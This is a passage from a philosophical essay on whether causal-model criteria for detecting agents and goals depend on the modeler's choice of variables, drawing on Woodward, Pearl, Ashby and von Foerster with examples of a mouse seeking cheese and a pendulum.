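Practical limits narrow the choice further. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* argues that scientists can justify their variables by the limits of their measurements, data and modeling techniques. Someone may reasonably model a mouse's turns instead of its nerve cells because a camera can record the turns, but this reason concerns the equipment rather than the mouse. Kenton and colleagues' first piece of advice also refers to the investigator, since it is to choose variables that represent whatever the modeler is concerned with. So the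 second premise is false if "arbitrary" means "without good reasons", but true if it means that the system by itself does not determine the choice.

It then matters how much the verdict varies among acceptable frames. For the mouse on the ice, four models contain at least two of the three variables (its choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese), and the algorithms should find one agent in each. The goal differs between models, because the mouse's position becomes the goal when the model leaves out the cheese. The model with all three variables corrects this mistake by showing that the position is only a means to getting the cheese.

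Nobody can be certain that a model includes every relevant variable, so the claim that the mouse wants cheese for its own sake remains open to revision. The claim that the mouse adapts to the ice in order to reach something is more secure. If an experimenter has seen the mouse's policy change with the ice, and that response stop when the mouse's choices no longer mattered, adding hunger to the model won't change either result.

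### When causes depend on the variables

The adaptation criterion relies on causal claims, and some of these also depend on the choice of variables. Suppose running warms the body by 1 degree directly and cools it by 1 degree through sweating. A model with only running and body temperature shows no effect. A model that also includes sweating shows that running raises body temperature when sweating is held fixed.

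In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation and manipulability, the philosopher James Woodward distinguishes two causal claims about a case with this structure. Running is not a total cause of a change in temperature, because changing it alone makes no difference. It is a direct cause in the larger model, because it makes a difference when the other variables stay fixed. The claims are compatible, and an experiment can test each. Woodward thinks the aims of an inquiry influence which variables are worth using, but once they are chosen, the system determines how they depend on one another.

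He adds that the truth of causal claims does not depend on people. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although there may be no way to change its pull without also disturbing the tides in some other way. We can still calculate from Newton's theory what the tides would do if the pull were different, even if nobody could ever move the moon.

This independence may have a limit. The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene. Philosophers disagree about whether he is right. If he is, a model of everything contains no agents by the adaptation criterion, but it also contains no causes. A critic who rejects purpose on these grounds should also be willing to deny that the moon causes the tides. Some critics might accept that, and hold that all causal claims require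 someone to separate a system from its surroundings. Purpose would then depend on the observer no more than other causal notions do, such as melting or breaking something.

### Relative to a frame but not up to the observer

The adaptation criterion's labels vary with the choice of variables, but the criterion can still be observer-independent in a basic sense. Relative to a given choice of variables, a label can hold whether or not anyone attributes it. The thermometer's designer would have drawn a different blueprint for a different scale even if nobody had ever modeled the workshop, and a hungry mouse would still follow the cheese if everyone stopped regarding the mouse as purposive. A banknote, by contrast, would lose its value if everyone stopped accepting it.

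Investigators can also get the same answer by following the same procedure if they agree on the variables, the changes to make, the system's boundary and the time allowed. The criterion fails only in the sense of frame-invariance, because the number of agents and which variables count as the decision and the goal can all change from one acceptable frame to another. The conclusion that purposiveness is "not a fact about the system alone" is therefore correct if it means that a complete statement of the verdict must mention a frame. It doesn't follow that the observer decides whether the statement is true.

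An investigator can still affect the verdict by choosing the frame. Suppose a company wants to show that its program does not try to influence users' opinions. It could leave those opinions out of the model, and every label in its diagram might still be correct. The right objection is that the diagram omits the variable people are asking about. A critic could raise and test this objection by adding users' opinions to the model and changing how those opinions respond to the program's recommendations.

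### The observer in cybernetics

In his early work on purposive machines, Ashby defined a system as a set of variables that an experimenter selects, because any real object has far too many to study. A pendulum, for example, has a temperature, a color and a chemical composition as well as an angle and a speed. Yet he also wrote that words such as "purposeful", though difficult to define, refer to "a real characteristic of behaviour".

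These views are compatible because he did not think every selection was equally good. He looked for sets of variables whose present values determine what happens next. A pendulum 4 degrees to the right of center may be swinging outward or back, so its angle alone does not determine its next position. If the experimenter adds its speed and direction, the three values together do. The experimenter chooses which variables to try, but whether they are sufficient depends on how the pendulum moves.

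In the 1970s the physicist Heinz von Foerster went further and called for a second-order cybernetics, a study of observing systems that would include the investigator as well as the thing investigated. He objected to the principle that a description should leave out the observer's properties, because only an observer with certain abilities can describe anything. He also distinguished observers who specify a system's purpose from observers who specify their own.

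He was right that a description requires someone to produce it, but it doesn't follow that the thing described requires an observer. A river exists whether or not anyone maps it. His approach is more persuasive when observation changes the system. A shopper who notices a researcher with a stopwatch may start to hurry, and a model that leaves out the researcher will then misrepresent the shopper's goals. In such cases, the model should include the researcher as a variable.

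Including investigators also creates a difficulty for the view that purposes exist only because someone attributes them. An investigator usually chooses a frame for a purpose, such as predicting where a mouse will go, and would choose different variables if these predicted badly. On this view, her purpose exists only if another observer attributes it to her or she attributes it to herself. The same question then arises about the purposes of whoever attributes it. Von Foerster might have welcomed this circularity, since circular processes were among his main interests. Others could avoid it by saying that people attribute purposes automatically, without a purpose in doing so, but this would not cover an investigator who spends a week deciding which variables to measure.
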